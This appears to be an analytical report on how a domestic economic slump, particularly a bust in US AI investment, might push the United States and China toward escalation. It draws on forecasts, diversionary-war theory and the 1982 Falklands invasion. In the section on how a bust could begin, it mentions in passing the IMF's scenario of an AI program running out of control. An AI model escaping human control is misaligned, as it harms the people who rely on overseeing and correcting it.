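# Domestic economic shocks as triggers for escalation in great-power AI competition

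## Economic shocks, escalation and the US-China AI rivalry

The idea that governments in trouble at home provoke conflicts abroad is centuries old, and political scientists have tested it for decades with mixed results. It is therefore unclear whether a recession or financial crisis in the United States or China would make a clash between them more likely. Their rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the question, because AI now helps to keep both economies growing. In the United States, four companies planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mainly on AI data centres (Veiga, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026). In China, a boom in AI-related exports powered the year's growth (AsiaOne, *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations*, 2026). A slump could therefore begin in the industry the two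 governments are competing over.

An economic shock is a sudden, large fall in output, jobs or asset prices, such as a recession or a financial crisis. Escalation is any step that makes a rivalry more intense or dangerous, from new trade controls to armed attack.

The first definition requires a shock to be both sudden and large. China has had a property downturn for years, and property investment in the first ten months of 2026 was 21.6% lower than a year earlier, yet the economy still grew 4.5% in the third quarter. The downturn is a drag on growth rather than a shock, though it would leave China less able to absorb one. The United States is closer to meeting the definition. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed more than 10% below its October peak on 20 November 2026.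 By 4 December it had recovered part of the loss, even after another bad day for AI shares. Xinhua (2026) reported 4% unemployment in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, although employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Investors still expected the central bank to raise interest rates, which central banks rarely do in a slump. Neither country was in an economic shock at the start of December 2026, but the AI sell-off was an obvious possible source of one.

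### What the two countries compete over

The United States and China lead in AI because each has nearly everything needed to develop and use it within its borders: companies that build advanced models (the systems behind chatbots and software agents), the money and electricity to run them, and a large military that wants to use them. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models. Chinese companies come next, some months behind. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are indispensable to the chip industry, but no other country has both leading model developers and armed forces on this scale.

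The United States and China compete over three main things, the first of which is AI models. Each government wants its own companies to build the most capable models and the rest of the world to adopt them. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Chinese models have spread far enough inside the United States that the Trump administration is considering requiring US companies to disclose their use of them.

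The US company Nvidia designs the chips that train and run many of the leading AI models, and the US government uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods abroad, to keep the best chips out of China. China's main source of leverage in return is its control over the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics and weapons makers need. In November 2026, more than a year after the trade war escalated, Chinese rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level.

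Finally, the two countries compete over military uses of AI. Both armed forces are building AI into drones and into systems that sort intelligence and choose targets, and each has reason to fear that the other will do it better. A country's supply of chips limits how large a model it can train, and the military systems depend on those models, so a loss in one area tends to spread to the others.

The two governments discuss some of these issues. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reported that they launched a dialogue on AI at a White House summit in September 2026. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, President Xi Jinping called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The talks have produced little so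 far. David Sacks, a fellow for Asia studies, concluded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the September meeting had made no headway on regulating AI.

Taiwan matters to models, chips and military use. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs, so a war or a closure of Taiwan's ports would cut the supply American model developers depend on. Chinese companies would suffer too, because they still rely on foreign parts and on trade through the same waters. Taiwan is also the most likely place for American and Chinese forces to clash. China claims the democratically governed island as its territory, and Taiwan's government rejects the claim. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but leaves open whether it would fight for the island. In Shenzhen, by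 the same official Chinese account, Xi told President Donald Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that his country "does not support" Taiwanese independence.

### A ladder of escalation

The term "escalation" is too broad to be useful without some ordering. The steps that matter most between the United States and China can be ranked in five levels, from least to most dangerous.

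1. Hostile rhetoric means public threats, accusations and warnings. The Chinese government's vow to retaliate against American curbs on chip sales is an example.

2. Trade controls include export controls, tariffs and limits on investment. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect.

3. Grey-zone pressure is coercion below the level of armed attack, such as air incursions and coast guard patrols. In February 2024 two Chinese men drowned near Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese-held islands a few kilometres off the Chinese coast, while fleeing a Taiwanese coast guard boat. China's coast guard then began regular patrols in the surrounding waters.

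4. A quarantine or blockade cuts off trade by sea or air. In a blockade, armed forces close the ports. In a quarantine, coast guard or customs officers close or inspect the traffic and present this as law enforcement. The US Navy's blockade of Iranian oil exports is a current example of the military kind. According to Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026), Iran had 136 million barrels stored outside the region when the war began, and the blockade has run that stock down to zero.

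5. Armed attack is the open use of force against another state's territory or troops. The United States and Israel took this step when they began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the date that Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle (2026) gave in *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds*.

American and Chinese conduct towards each other in 2026 stays on the lower three rungs. The examples for the upper two come from a war between the United States and a much weaker state without nuclear weapons, so a blockade of Taiwan may not run the same course. It would probably still put the blockaded side under growing pressure to respond. Iran has responded to its blockade by attacking shipping, with 37 confirmed attacks on vessels in October, the highest monthly total of the war. Governments also choose between steps within a rung. Hamidreza Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group,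 thinks Iran hits individual tankers because an assault on the region's energy plants could provoke a much wider confrontation.

The order reflects the danger of fighting, not economic cost, so a cut in rare-earth shipments can do more economic damage than a month of patrols around Kinmen. Governments can also skip a rung, stand on several at once, or step back down. They can do this while their leaders stay on good personal terms, as when Trump and Xi hugged at Shenzhen airport the day before the chip rule came into force.

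### Three claims about slumps and conflict

People who worry about slumps and war often conflate three claims: that a slump causes war, that it makes escalation short of armed attack more likely, and that it changes what each side can bargain for. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

The claim about war is the boldest and the hardest to test. Great-power wars are rare and recessions are common, so nearly every recession passes without such a war. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since 1945, and none led to open war with the Soviet Union. A slump might still be decisive in a rare case where other causes were already present, so this record does not refute the claim. But anyone who predicts war from a slump has to explain why it would differ from all those that did not lead to war.

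The second claim is easier to check because lesser escalation happens often enough to count. Lesser escalation can also lead to war, since a patrol or an inspection at sea can go wrong and draw both sides further than either intended. But it is hard to tell cause from coincidence, as November 2026 shows. The new chip rule took effect on a Thursday, and the S&P 500 fell 3.7% the next day. In the same week, a House committee report called for limits on investment in China's aerospace sector, and a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. AsiaOne attributed the administration's tougher line on chips to a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage, which had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign earlier that month. From the timing alone, these events would look like economic fear feeding hostility.

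Escalation can also cause economic shocks. The S&P 500's previous fall of more than 10% came in March 2025, when investors were worried about the trade war, and Troise and Veiga attributed part of Nvidia's losses in November 2026 to worry about the company after Huang's departure. Finding a slump and escalation together is therefore weak evidence about which caused the other.

The bargaining claim concerns the terms of a deal, and it has no fixed direction. A government with a failing economy may want calmer markets and more exports badly enough to make concessions, and its rival may notice and demand more. Something like this is already visible without a slump, following the Republican Party's losses in the November 2026 midterm elections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group,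 who said a farm deal with China could help Trump at home, particularly in agricultural states. Chinese negotiators are in no hurry. China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has delivered only a fraction of its other farm purchases, and Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, described a deliberate policy of keeping promises "step by step". China can use the concessions it holds back as leverage if the American position hardens.

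A deep American slump would presumably strengthen China's bargaining position. Trump might then offer looser chip controls, or softer language on Taiwan, in return for Chinese purchases and calm markets. Neither government would have escalated, and the immediate risk of a clash might even fall, but the balance of the AI rivalry would have shifted toward China. It is harder to say whether a later clash would become less likely, since a Chinese government that had benefited from waiting might expect to win more by applying pressure.

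### The setting at the end of 2026

The war with Iran is in its tenth month, and oil costs roughly 30% more than it did before. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* found in August that the largest oil supply disruption in market history had barely slowed global growth. Demand inside China is weak. Retail sales in October were only 0.4% higher than a year earlier, and AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* described the government's growth target of 4.5% to 5.0% as its lowest in decades. In the United States, investors doubt that AI companies will earn enough to justify their spending. The US and Chinese presidents have met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen since May and expect to meet again in Miami in December. The trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027.

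A slump could change the risk of escalation in four main ways. The best known is diversion, in which a leader in trouble starts or sharpens a conflict abroad to relieve pressure at home. The second is fear of decline, which can push a government to act now because it expects to be weaker later. Azizi thinks Iran's leaders may come to reason this way as the blockade drains their revenue. Third, a slump can give the healthier state a chance to press its claims while its rival is distracted and short of money. The fourth, retrenchment, works against the other three, because a government short of money may cut military spending, shed commitments abroad and look for a deal.

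Several of these can operate at once in different countries. An American slump might push the US government towards retrenchment and also persuade Chinese leaders that they had an opening over Taiwan.

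## How a slump could begin in a leading AI state

An AI investment bust is a sharp fall in spending on AI data centres and chips and in the share prices that depend on it. It would probably start in the United States, where the spending is largest. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centres and related infrastructure will pass $10 trillion in the seven years to 2032, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). That is about 3.6% of GDP a year, more than the railways, the electricity grid or the internet required.

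### Why companies may be building too much

The companies can earn this money back only if AI revenue grows enormously. *AI崩盘终极推演*, by 董, summarises an October 2026 note by Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard. Perkins cites studies estimating that the industry will need $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, about 14 times the present level. He also says that roughly 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, most of them loss-making start-ups funded by investors.

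Companies may overbuild even if their managers are realistic about AI. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market. Suppose, as in a simple textbook contest, that two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each gets a share equal to its share of their combined spending. If both spend $20 billion, each takes half the market and makes a profit of $30 billion. If one raises its spending to $25 billion, its share rises to about 56% and its profit to $30.6 billion. The other then has a reason to do the same. Once both spend $25 billion, each has half the market again but makes a profit of only $25 billion, $5 billion less than when both spent $20 billion.

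The BIS paper builds a fuller version of this, fits it to company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that AI companies invest about 50% more than would be best for society. Where cheaper AI attracts few new buyers, investment reaches about three times the efficient level, because extra capacity mostly divides up the same revenue. Taken at face value, the 50% figure means that a third of current spending is excess. For the four biggest spenders, that would be up to $240 billion of their 2026 plans, though this is a crude calculation because the estimate is for the whole industry. The result depends on the assumption that a few companies will win most of the market, and it counts only economic returns. A government that sees data centres as an asset in its rivalry with China may welcome the extra capacity.

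### From falling shares to cancelled construction

Perkins argues that slower growth in AI spending would be enough to cause a bust, even if spending did not fall, because much of the industry's revenue is other AI companies' investment. If the big data-centre owners raise their chip orders from $500 billion to $750 billion, chipmakers' sales grow by 50%. If the owners then order $750 billion again, sales growth drops to zero, and shares priced on the expectation of another 50% increase in sales lose value.

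Rising interest rates could have the same effect. The investor Ruchir Sharma argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the bond market is the most likely trigger, according to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). The US government's deficit is more than 6% of GDP, and if investors demand higher interest to lend to it, other borrowers will have to pay more too. Higher rates also reduce what future profits are worth today, and most AI profits are far in the future. A $100 profit ten years from now is worth about $61 today at 5% interest and about $56 at 6%.

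In the worst of three scenarios that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October 2026, confidence collapses because AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. The IMF adds that an AI program running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack that used AI, could also destroy confidence. If investigators traced such an attack to China, the economic shock and a serious escalation would happen at the same time.

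Falling share prices would then make borrowing more expensive. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe the IMF's concern about circular deals, in which one AI company finances another that has promised to buy its products. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023, in which investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and received commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

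An investor in a circular AI deal can lose twice. Suppose a cloud company buys a $10 billion stake in a model developer, which promises to rent $40 billion of computing from it. If the developer's customers leave, the stake loses its value and the rent stops coming in. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", as Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. About $320 billion of the debt is owed by the companies that received the money, which are financially weaker.

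The large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are also borrowing more. They now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider safe), up from less than 1% in 2024, and some of their debt does not appear on their balance sheets. Perkins gives the example of Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of it to an investment firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, backed by Meta's promise to rent the site for 20 years. Because Meta split the lease into five four-year terms, little of this debt shows in its accounts. Perkins estimates that such hidden commitments total $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion across the industry.

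Leases like these usually contain exit clauses, according to the BIS's annual report, as covered by Fortune (2026). A hyperscaler that lost confidence could therefore stop renting, leaving the lenders with a building full of specialised hardware. The price of that hardware would already be falling because other owners would be selling the same chips. This glut would also change what the US government could achieve by restricting chip exports.

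Some of this had begun by October 2026. In the week of the IMF's annual meetings, semiconductor shares fell, and so did the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and has paid up to 15% interest on some of its borrowing. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock-market listings, citing volatile markets.

Companies would then cancel data-centre construction. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, counted more than 3,000 US data centres planned or under construction. The engineering and building contractors on these projects have weak balance sheets, so many could fail soon after orders stopped. Perkins expects about 800,000 jobs connected with data-centre construction to disappear.

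### Households and jobs

For most Americans, the main effect would probably come through their savings. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark a recession* calculates that a fall in shares on the scale of the dotcom bust would cut household net worth by 8% and consumer spending by about 1.6% of GDP. Americans' net worth is close to six times annual GDP, so the loss would equal nearly half a year's output. The calculation therefore assumes that households cut their yearly spending by a little over three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. They have some room to do so because they have been saving less than before the Covid-19 pandemic.

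The Economist expects this to matter far more than the loss of AI investment itself, because the United States imports many of the chips. If a US company cancels a $10 billion order for chips made in Taiwan, American investment and imports both fall by $10 billion, so US GDP hardly changes and Taiwan's GDP falls instead. Perkins disagrees. He thinks the drop in AI spending alone would take about two percentage points off US GDP, presumably because buildings, power equipment and wages account for so much of the cost.

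Jobs would recover more slowly than share prices. After the dotcom bust, US employment began to fall in March 2001 and took four years to return to its earlier level, according to the CEPR, a Washington think tank. That was the longest such stretch since the Great Depression, even though economists usually call the recession mild.

### What the models estimate

The most detailed estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg, and is described in 凤凰网's *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026). In June 2026 Bloomberg's economists modelled how the world economy would respond if the S&P 500 fell by 20%, about half the dotcom fall, while uncertainty rose, companies paid more to borrow and data-centre building stopped. In the model, world output is about $1.6 trillion, or 1.3%, lower in the first year, a loss larger than Switzerland's annual output.

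A crash at the start of 2027 would cut US investment by 3% and take 1.5 points off the growth of about 2% that Bloomberg's economists otherwise expected that year. Output would shrink for two quarters in a row, which meets a common definition of a recession, though the economists describe it as the edge of one. Taiwan would lose about 4% of its GDP and South Korea more than 2%. Taiwan's economy grew by almost 9% in 2025, largely because of TSMC, and its recent export growth has come entirely from chips and other electronics, according to Haver Analytics, a data company. Exports of other goods have often fallen. A bust would therefore leave Taiwan poorer and, for a time, with a less valuable product to bargain with.

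Other forecasters disagree about how much damage a given fall in shares would do.

| Forecaster | Fall in US shares | Effect on the United States | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, June 2026 | 20% | Growth 1.5 points lower; two quarters of contraction | World output 1.3% lower; Taiwan 4% lower; South Korea over 2% lower |
| TS Lombard, October 2026 | 30%, and 40% for technology shares | GDP about 2 points lower; a mild recession | European shares do better than American ones |
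| Fitch | 35% in six months | GDP shrinks by 0.6% in 2027 | World growth below 1%; Canada and Mexico lose over 2% |
| The Economist | Similar to the dotcom bust | Consumer spending lower by 1.6% of GDP; recession | Weaker demand for Chinese and European goods |
| S&P Global, December 2025 | Over 50% | 2.5 million jobs lost; no recession | Europe and Asia-Pacific suffer most |

The figures for Fitch, a credit-rating company, come from Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*. S&P Global (2025), another credit-rating company, assumed that overindebted technology companies would default and banks would cut lending, and still found no American recession. Bloomberg's economists, who call their results rough, found two quarters of contraction after a much smaller fall in shares. The results probably differ because the models make different assumptions about confidence,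 credit and government help, none of which anyone can measure in advance.

The IMF's scenarios for a fall in AI shares have become more pessimistic. Its *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) recalls an October 2025 scenario in which a moderate fall took 0.4 points off world growth. In the October 2026 scenario, a crash takes up to 1.3 points off growth in 2028. The IMF stresses that this is not a forecast and does not say which of its three scenarios is most likely. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF's central forecast has the US economy growing by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 as the boom in AI demand moderates.

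### A dotcom-style bust or another 2008

The dotcom bust of 2000 mostly hurt shareholders. In 2008 banks were close to collapse, and lending fell sharply across the economy. The difference matters for the rivalry because a banking crisis puts more people out of work and gives a government less time to think.

Most forecasters expect a slump closer to the dot-com crash of 2000 than to the 2008 financial crisis. In Bloomberg's scenario, defaults rise but the financial system holds. Perkins expects credit losses of $125 billion to $190 billion, mainly on loans to smaller cloud companies and independent model developers. Banks and funds could absorb losses of that size. The hyperscalers should survive, partly because they entered the boom with a great deal of cash, as Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, notes. The housing slump that led to the 2008 crisis was also larger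 than a data-centre slump is likely to be. The CEPR's figures show US home building falling from 6.7% of GDP in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010, a drop of 4.3 points. Even a complete halt in data-centre spending would cut only 3.6 points, and part of that would be spending on imported chips.

A more severe slump is possible because outsiders cannot see some of the debt. The BIS warned that companies disclose little about data-centre leases, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Zhang Tao, its representative for Asia and the Pacific, said a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes". Much of the lending comes from private credit funds, which lend to companies directly and face lighter rules than banks. Some of these funds have promised to lend on demand, and in a crisis borrowers would draw on those promises just as the funds ran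 short. The funds also owe money to banks. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's latest stress test, banks holding 22% of global banking assets ended with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

The dotcom comparison seems better on present evidence, because cash-rich companies and their shareholders would take most of the losses. But official opinion has grown more pessimistic. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, judged the risks to financial stability moderate. In April the IMF expected a slowdown in circular financing to have only a modest effect. By October it had named an AI correction as one of the three main dangers to world markets, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Rising bond yields could also cause an AI correction, and the two together would be harder to contain than either alone.

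### China's different weak points

A slump in China would probably begin more slowly and in a different sector, property. The fall in property investment hurts households, who hold much of their savings in housing, and local governments, which used to get much of their income from selling land to developers. Many local governments also borrowed heavily, often through companies they own, to pay for roads and industrial parks. In November 2024 the central government approved a 10 trillion yuan plan (about $1.4 trillion) to replace some of this hidden debt with cheaper official bonds.

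Deflation, a general fall in prices, makes these debts harder to repay. A city that owes 100 million yuan still owes that amount after prices, wages and tax receipts have fallen. The Economist described China's economy as deflationary. Retail sales are almost flat, so companies have little room to raise prices.

The AI boom has hidden much of the weakness in Asian economies, where a steep rise in exports has made up for poor consumption at home. South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier. China gains from the boom by selling electronics and other equipment, and it is also a major buyer. Together, China and the United States account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

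An American AI bust would hurt China by reducing its exports. Orders for AI equipment would fall, and American families would buy fewer other Chinese goods. China's third-quarter growth was already at the bottom of the government's target range, so even a modest loss of exports could make the government publicly miss its target. A fall in Chinese AI shares might add to the damage, but the wealth effect would be weaker than the one The Economist calculated for the United States, because fewer Chinese households own shares. A wave of defaults by local governments or property developers would do more harm, and it could happen without an AI bust.

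### Jobs lost to AI itself

Successful AI could also cause a slump if companies used it to replace workers faster than those workers could find new jobs. In October 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami". She said that AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide over time and that some of this had already happened. That figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates, so it is not a forecast of unemployment.

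The national figures do not yet show a shock. US unemployment is still low, and November's job losses were tiny for a workforce of about 170 million. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to expand what the economy can produce in the long run, though possibly with setbacks along the way. Canada's central bank governor, Tiff Macklem, thinks the transition could be disruptive.

Rapid job loss to AI would make an investment bust somewhat less likely, because if AI replaces many workers, its makers will probably earn enough to justify their data centres. If it replaces few, they may not. A government could still face both, since companies that have lost money in a crash often turn to automation to cut costs.

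### How each government would cushion a slump

In the United States, the Federal Reserve would respond first. Bloomberg's economists expect it to cut interest rates three or four times after a crash, as weaker demand brings inflation down. Perkins also thinks it has plenty of room to cut. But Vamvakidis and Wu argue that high government debt, the return of inflation and higher borrowing costs leave policymakers much less room to act than in past crises.

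This disagreement is mainly about inflation, which the war with Iran has raised by making oil expensive. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* gives two reasons to think the oil shock will fade. Shipments through the Strait of Hormuz should resume, and economies use less energy per unit of output than they once did. If the shock fades, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates freely. But cuts will help less if the slump begins with a rise in long-term bond yields, because the central bank sets short-term rates and investors set most long-term rates.

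Congress could cut taxes or send money to households, as it did in 2008 and 2020. But the federal deficit is now more than 6% of GDP, up from about 1% in 2007, and more borrowing could push up the bond yields that caused the trouble. A large package would probably also need Democratic votes after the Republican losses in the midterm elections. The administration might find it easier to help only AI companies, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. Voters who had lost their jobs might resent that.

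China's government owns the largest banks and can tell them to keep lending to struggling developers and local authorities. State funds can buy shares to slow a fall, and capital controls make it hard for savers to move their money abroad. A sudden collapse like the one in 2008 is therefore less likely in China, though the bad loans remain and growth may stay weak for longer. The government has tended to support factories rather than household incomes. If it did so again during a global slump, Chinese companies would try to sell their surplus goods abroad, and other countries might respond with tariffs.

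The timing of a slump would affect how much political damage it did, particularly in the United States. Perkins expects the boom to end in early 2028, and in the IMF's crash scenario growth suffers most that same year. Interest-rate cuts usually take a year or more to have their full effect on jobs. Americans elect a president in November 2028, and many would vote before the cuts had helped much.

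## Why a slump might lead a government to use force

A president whose party faced an election in the middle of a slump would have a motive to start a conflict abroad as a diversion. Dictators can have the same motive, though they usually fear a coup or an uprising more than a vote. It is less clear how the conflict would help the leader, and different explanations lead to different predictions about when leaders fight and whom they choose to fight.

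### From group cohesion to diversionary war

The sociologist Georg Simmel was the first to treat the idea systematically. He argued that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united and more centralised, and that war can be a divided state's last chance to overcome its divisions, though it can also break the state up for good. In 1956 another sociologist, Lewis Coser, argued that an outside conflict unites a group only if the group already has some minimum of unity and its members generally believe the threat is to them all. Otherwise the conflict makes the divisions worse.

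The political scientist Jack Levy noted in *Domestic Politics and War* that scholars cited Coser more than anyone else on this subject but often left out his conditions. Those conditions matter for an AI investment bust. If the bust hurt most Americans moderately, the country might stay united enough for a foreign crisis to strengthen that unity. If voters blamed the AI companies and the politicians who had rescued them, a confrontation with China over AI might look like a defence of those companies and divide the country further.

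The historian Arno Mayer, whose work Levy discusses, suggested that leaders hold back from diversionary conflicts when tensions at home are already acute or the risk of defeat is too great. If so, the danger may be greatest in a moderate slump, because a mild one gives a leader little motive and a very severe one may make war too dangerous to try. Nobody has established how deep a slump must be before the danger starts to rise or fall.

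By the 1980s historians had listed many wars that seemed to fit the theory. Before Russia fought Japan in 1904, its interior minister reportedly hoped for "a short victorious war" to hold off revolution. Russia lost, and a revolution broke out in 1905. Statistical studies, however, mostly found little or no link between trouble at home and conflict abroad.

Levy (1989), in *The Diversionary Theory of War*, blamed much of this gap on the statistical studies. His main complaint, quoted in Hristoulas (1996), *Domestic Instability, Government Popularity and the Causes of International Conflict*, was that researchers rarely asked which states turn to which kinds of conflict, under what conditions, and in response to what threats to their leaders. For example, Hristoulas argues, a test that treats all unrest as a motive for war implies that President George H. W. Bush might have invaded another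 country because of the 1992 Los Angeles riots.

Levy also thought the studies could not separate cause from effect. Unrest in one country may lead its government to attack a neighbour, or tempt the neighbour to attack first. A war can also cause unrest, because governments tax and conscript people to fight it. All three produce the same correlation between unrest and war, but only the first is diversion.

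### How a conflict could help a leader

The mechanism closest to Simmel's is scapegoating, in which a leader persuades people who blame the government for a bad economy to blame foreigners instead. An American president could blame job losses on Chinese theft of AI technology, and Chinese officials could blame weak growth on American chip controls. Such accusations may be enough to shift the blame without any use of force.

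The rally effect is a short-lived rise in a leader's approval during an international crisis. People support the leader because the country seems to be in danger, even if their view of the economy has not changed. Levy wrote that support for an American president invariably rises just after a use of force, however unwise or unsuccessful, though he also cited research that qualified this claim.

A government can also use a conflict to show competence. Voters often cannot tell whether a recession was the government's fault, so they may look for other evidence of its ability, such as success abroad. A leader who wants a scapegoat should pick a traditional adversary, whereas one who wants to look capable should pick a strong opponent, because beating a weak one proves little. Peace Science Digest describes a study in which leaders facing unrest tended to avoid traditional adversaries and choose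 more powerful targets, which fits the competence explanation better. It is unclear how this finding applies to the United States and China, since each is both a traditional adversary of the other and very powerful.

The last mechanism is gambling for resurrection, in which a leader takes a risk with poor odds because they expect to lose office otherwise. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, used the phrase for leaders who keep fighting a losing war. Citizens usually know less than their government about whether a war is wise, so they judge it by the result. Removing leaders who lose discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue. Similarly, an ice hockey team that is a goal down with a minute left may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, even though it will probably concede another goal,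 because it expects to lose otherwise.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders can have this motive even when citizens are fully informed. Suppose, in a simplified version of their model, that a leader stays in office if a war ends with a result worth at least 50 points out of 100 to the country. A leader heading for 30 points would lose office. An offensive that is equally likely to end at 5 or 55 has the same average, 30, but gives the leader an even chance of staying in office. A leader heading for 70 points would refuse a similar gamble between 45 and 95, because they would stay in office without it. Goemans and Fey use this reasoning to explain why German leaders began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the First World War.

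### The gamble in numbers

The same reasoning applies to starting a war. Suppose a leader has a chance Q of keeping office if there is no war. If there is a war, the country wins with chance p. The leader then survives a victory with chance W and a defeat with chance L. A leader who cares only about office will choose war when

pW + (1 − p)L > Q

If the country has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), and the leader has an 80% chance of surviving a victory and a 5% chance of surviving a defeat, the leader's overall chance of surviving a war is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%. A leader with a 70% chance of surviving in peacetime would therefore stay at peace, but would fight if a slump cut that chance to 30%. Against a stronger enemy, with p = 0.3, the chance of surviving a war falls to 27.5%, so the leader would stay at peace even in the slump.

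The inequality also gives the chance of victory above which war improves a leader's chance of surviving, which is (Q − L)/(W − L). This is 0.65/0.75, or about 87%, for the secure leader and 0.25/0.75, or about 33%, for the leader in the slump. A leader with a 5% chance of surviving in peacetime has nothing to lose by defeat and would fight at any odds. Real leaders also care about casualties, their country's future and their own place in history, so most would need better odds than these.

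A slump can therefore lead to this kind of war only if it threatens the leader's hold on office, and many slumps do not. Trump cannot run for president again in 2028, so he would be gambling mainly to improve his party's chances. Xi faces no popular election, so a year of weak growth would threaten his position only if it turned powerful people in the Communist Party against him.

A leader also needs a target they can beat. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and large armed forces, so neither could count on winning an open war with the other. A leader looking for a quick success would do better to choose a smaller country, or a limited aim such as forcing a few ships to turn back.

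Finally, the leader must have no better remedy. In the example, war raises the chance of survival from 30% to 42.5%. If a stimulus package could raise it to 45%, the leader would have no reason to fight. Oakes (2006), in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, argued that governments facing unrest choose between diversion, reform and repression, and that they may turn to war mainly because they cannot manage the other two. She emphasized a state's ability to raise money from its own society, since reform and repression can both be expensive.

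Politics can also prevent a government from remedying a slump. *Democracy and Diversion*, a study of industrialised democracies from 1950 to 1997, found that leaders with minority governments or divided parties were more likely to start disputes in bad economic times, and attributed this to their expectation that others would resist their economic plans. An American stimulus package could meet similar resistance in Congress, whereas China's leaders control the country's largest banks and can suppress protest more easily.

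Blaming foreigners is less risky than using force. If hostile speeches and new tariffs restored most of a leader's lost support, war would add danger but little further support. Diversionary conflict between the United States and China is therefore more plausible at low levels of escalation than at high ones, although a leader who saw no benefit from milder measures might be tempted to escalate further.

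### Argentina and the Falklands, 1982

Argentina claims the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas and which Britain has held since 1833. A military junta had ruled Argentina since 1976. By early 1982 the economy was in crisis, with inflation of about 130% and unemployment of about 13%, according to *Time* magazine. On 30 March the junta violently put down a union demonstration, and on 2 April Argentine troops landed on the islands.

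The public rallied behind the invasion, as a diversionary leader would hope. The union leader Saul Ubaldini, whom the junta had jailed after the demonstration, offered to lead a union delegation to the islands. Even the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, a group that campaigned for people the junta had abducted, joined the patriotic displays. But Britain sent a fleet and recaptured the islands in June, and the defeated junta gave up power.

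Many observers thought the motive was obvious. Ronald Reagan, then the US president, later wrote that the junta's members were trying "to save their government". Levy listed the invasion among the cases that writers widely attributed to a diversionary motive. Oakes attributed it to unrest combined with the junta's limited ability to raise money, which left it unable to buy off or suppress its opponents.

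The dates fit this reading poorly. On 15 December 1981, according to *The Year of the Malvinas*, Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander and a junta member, secretly ordered a plan to occupy the islands, to "take them but not necessarily to keep them". *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001) dates the junta's decision to 6 January 1982, when it agreed to invade if talks with Britain in February failed. The invasion force sailed on 28 March, two days before the demonstration. The junta had planned to land later in the year but moved the date forward because it suspected that a dispute over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another British island, would soon bring British warships to the area.

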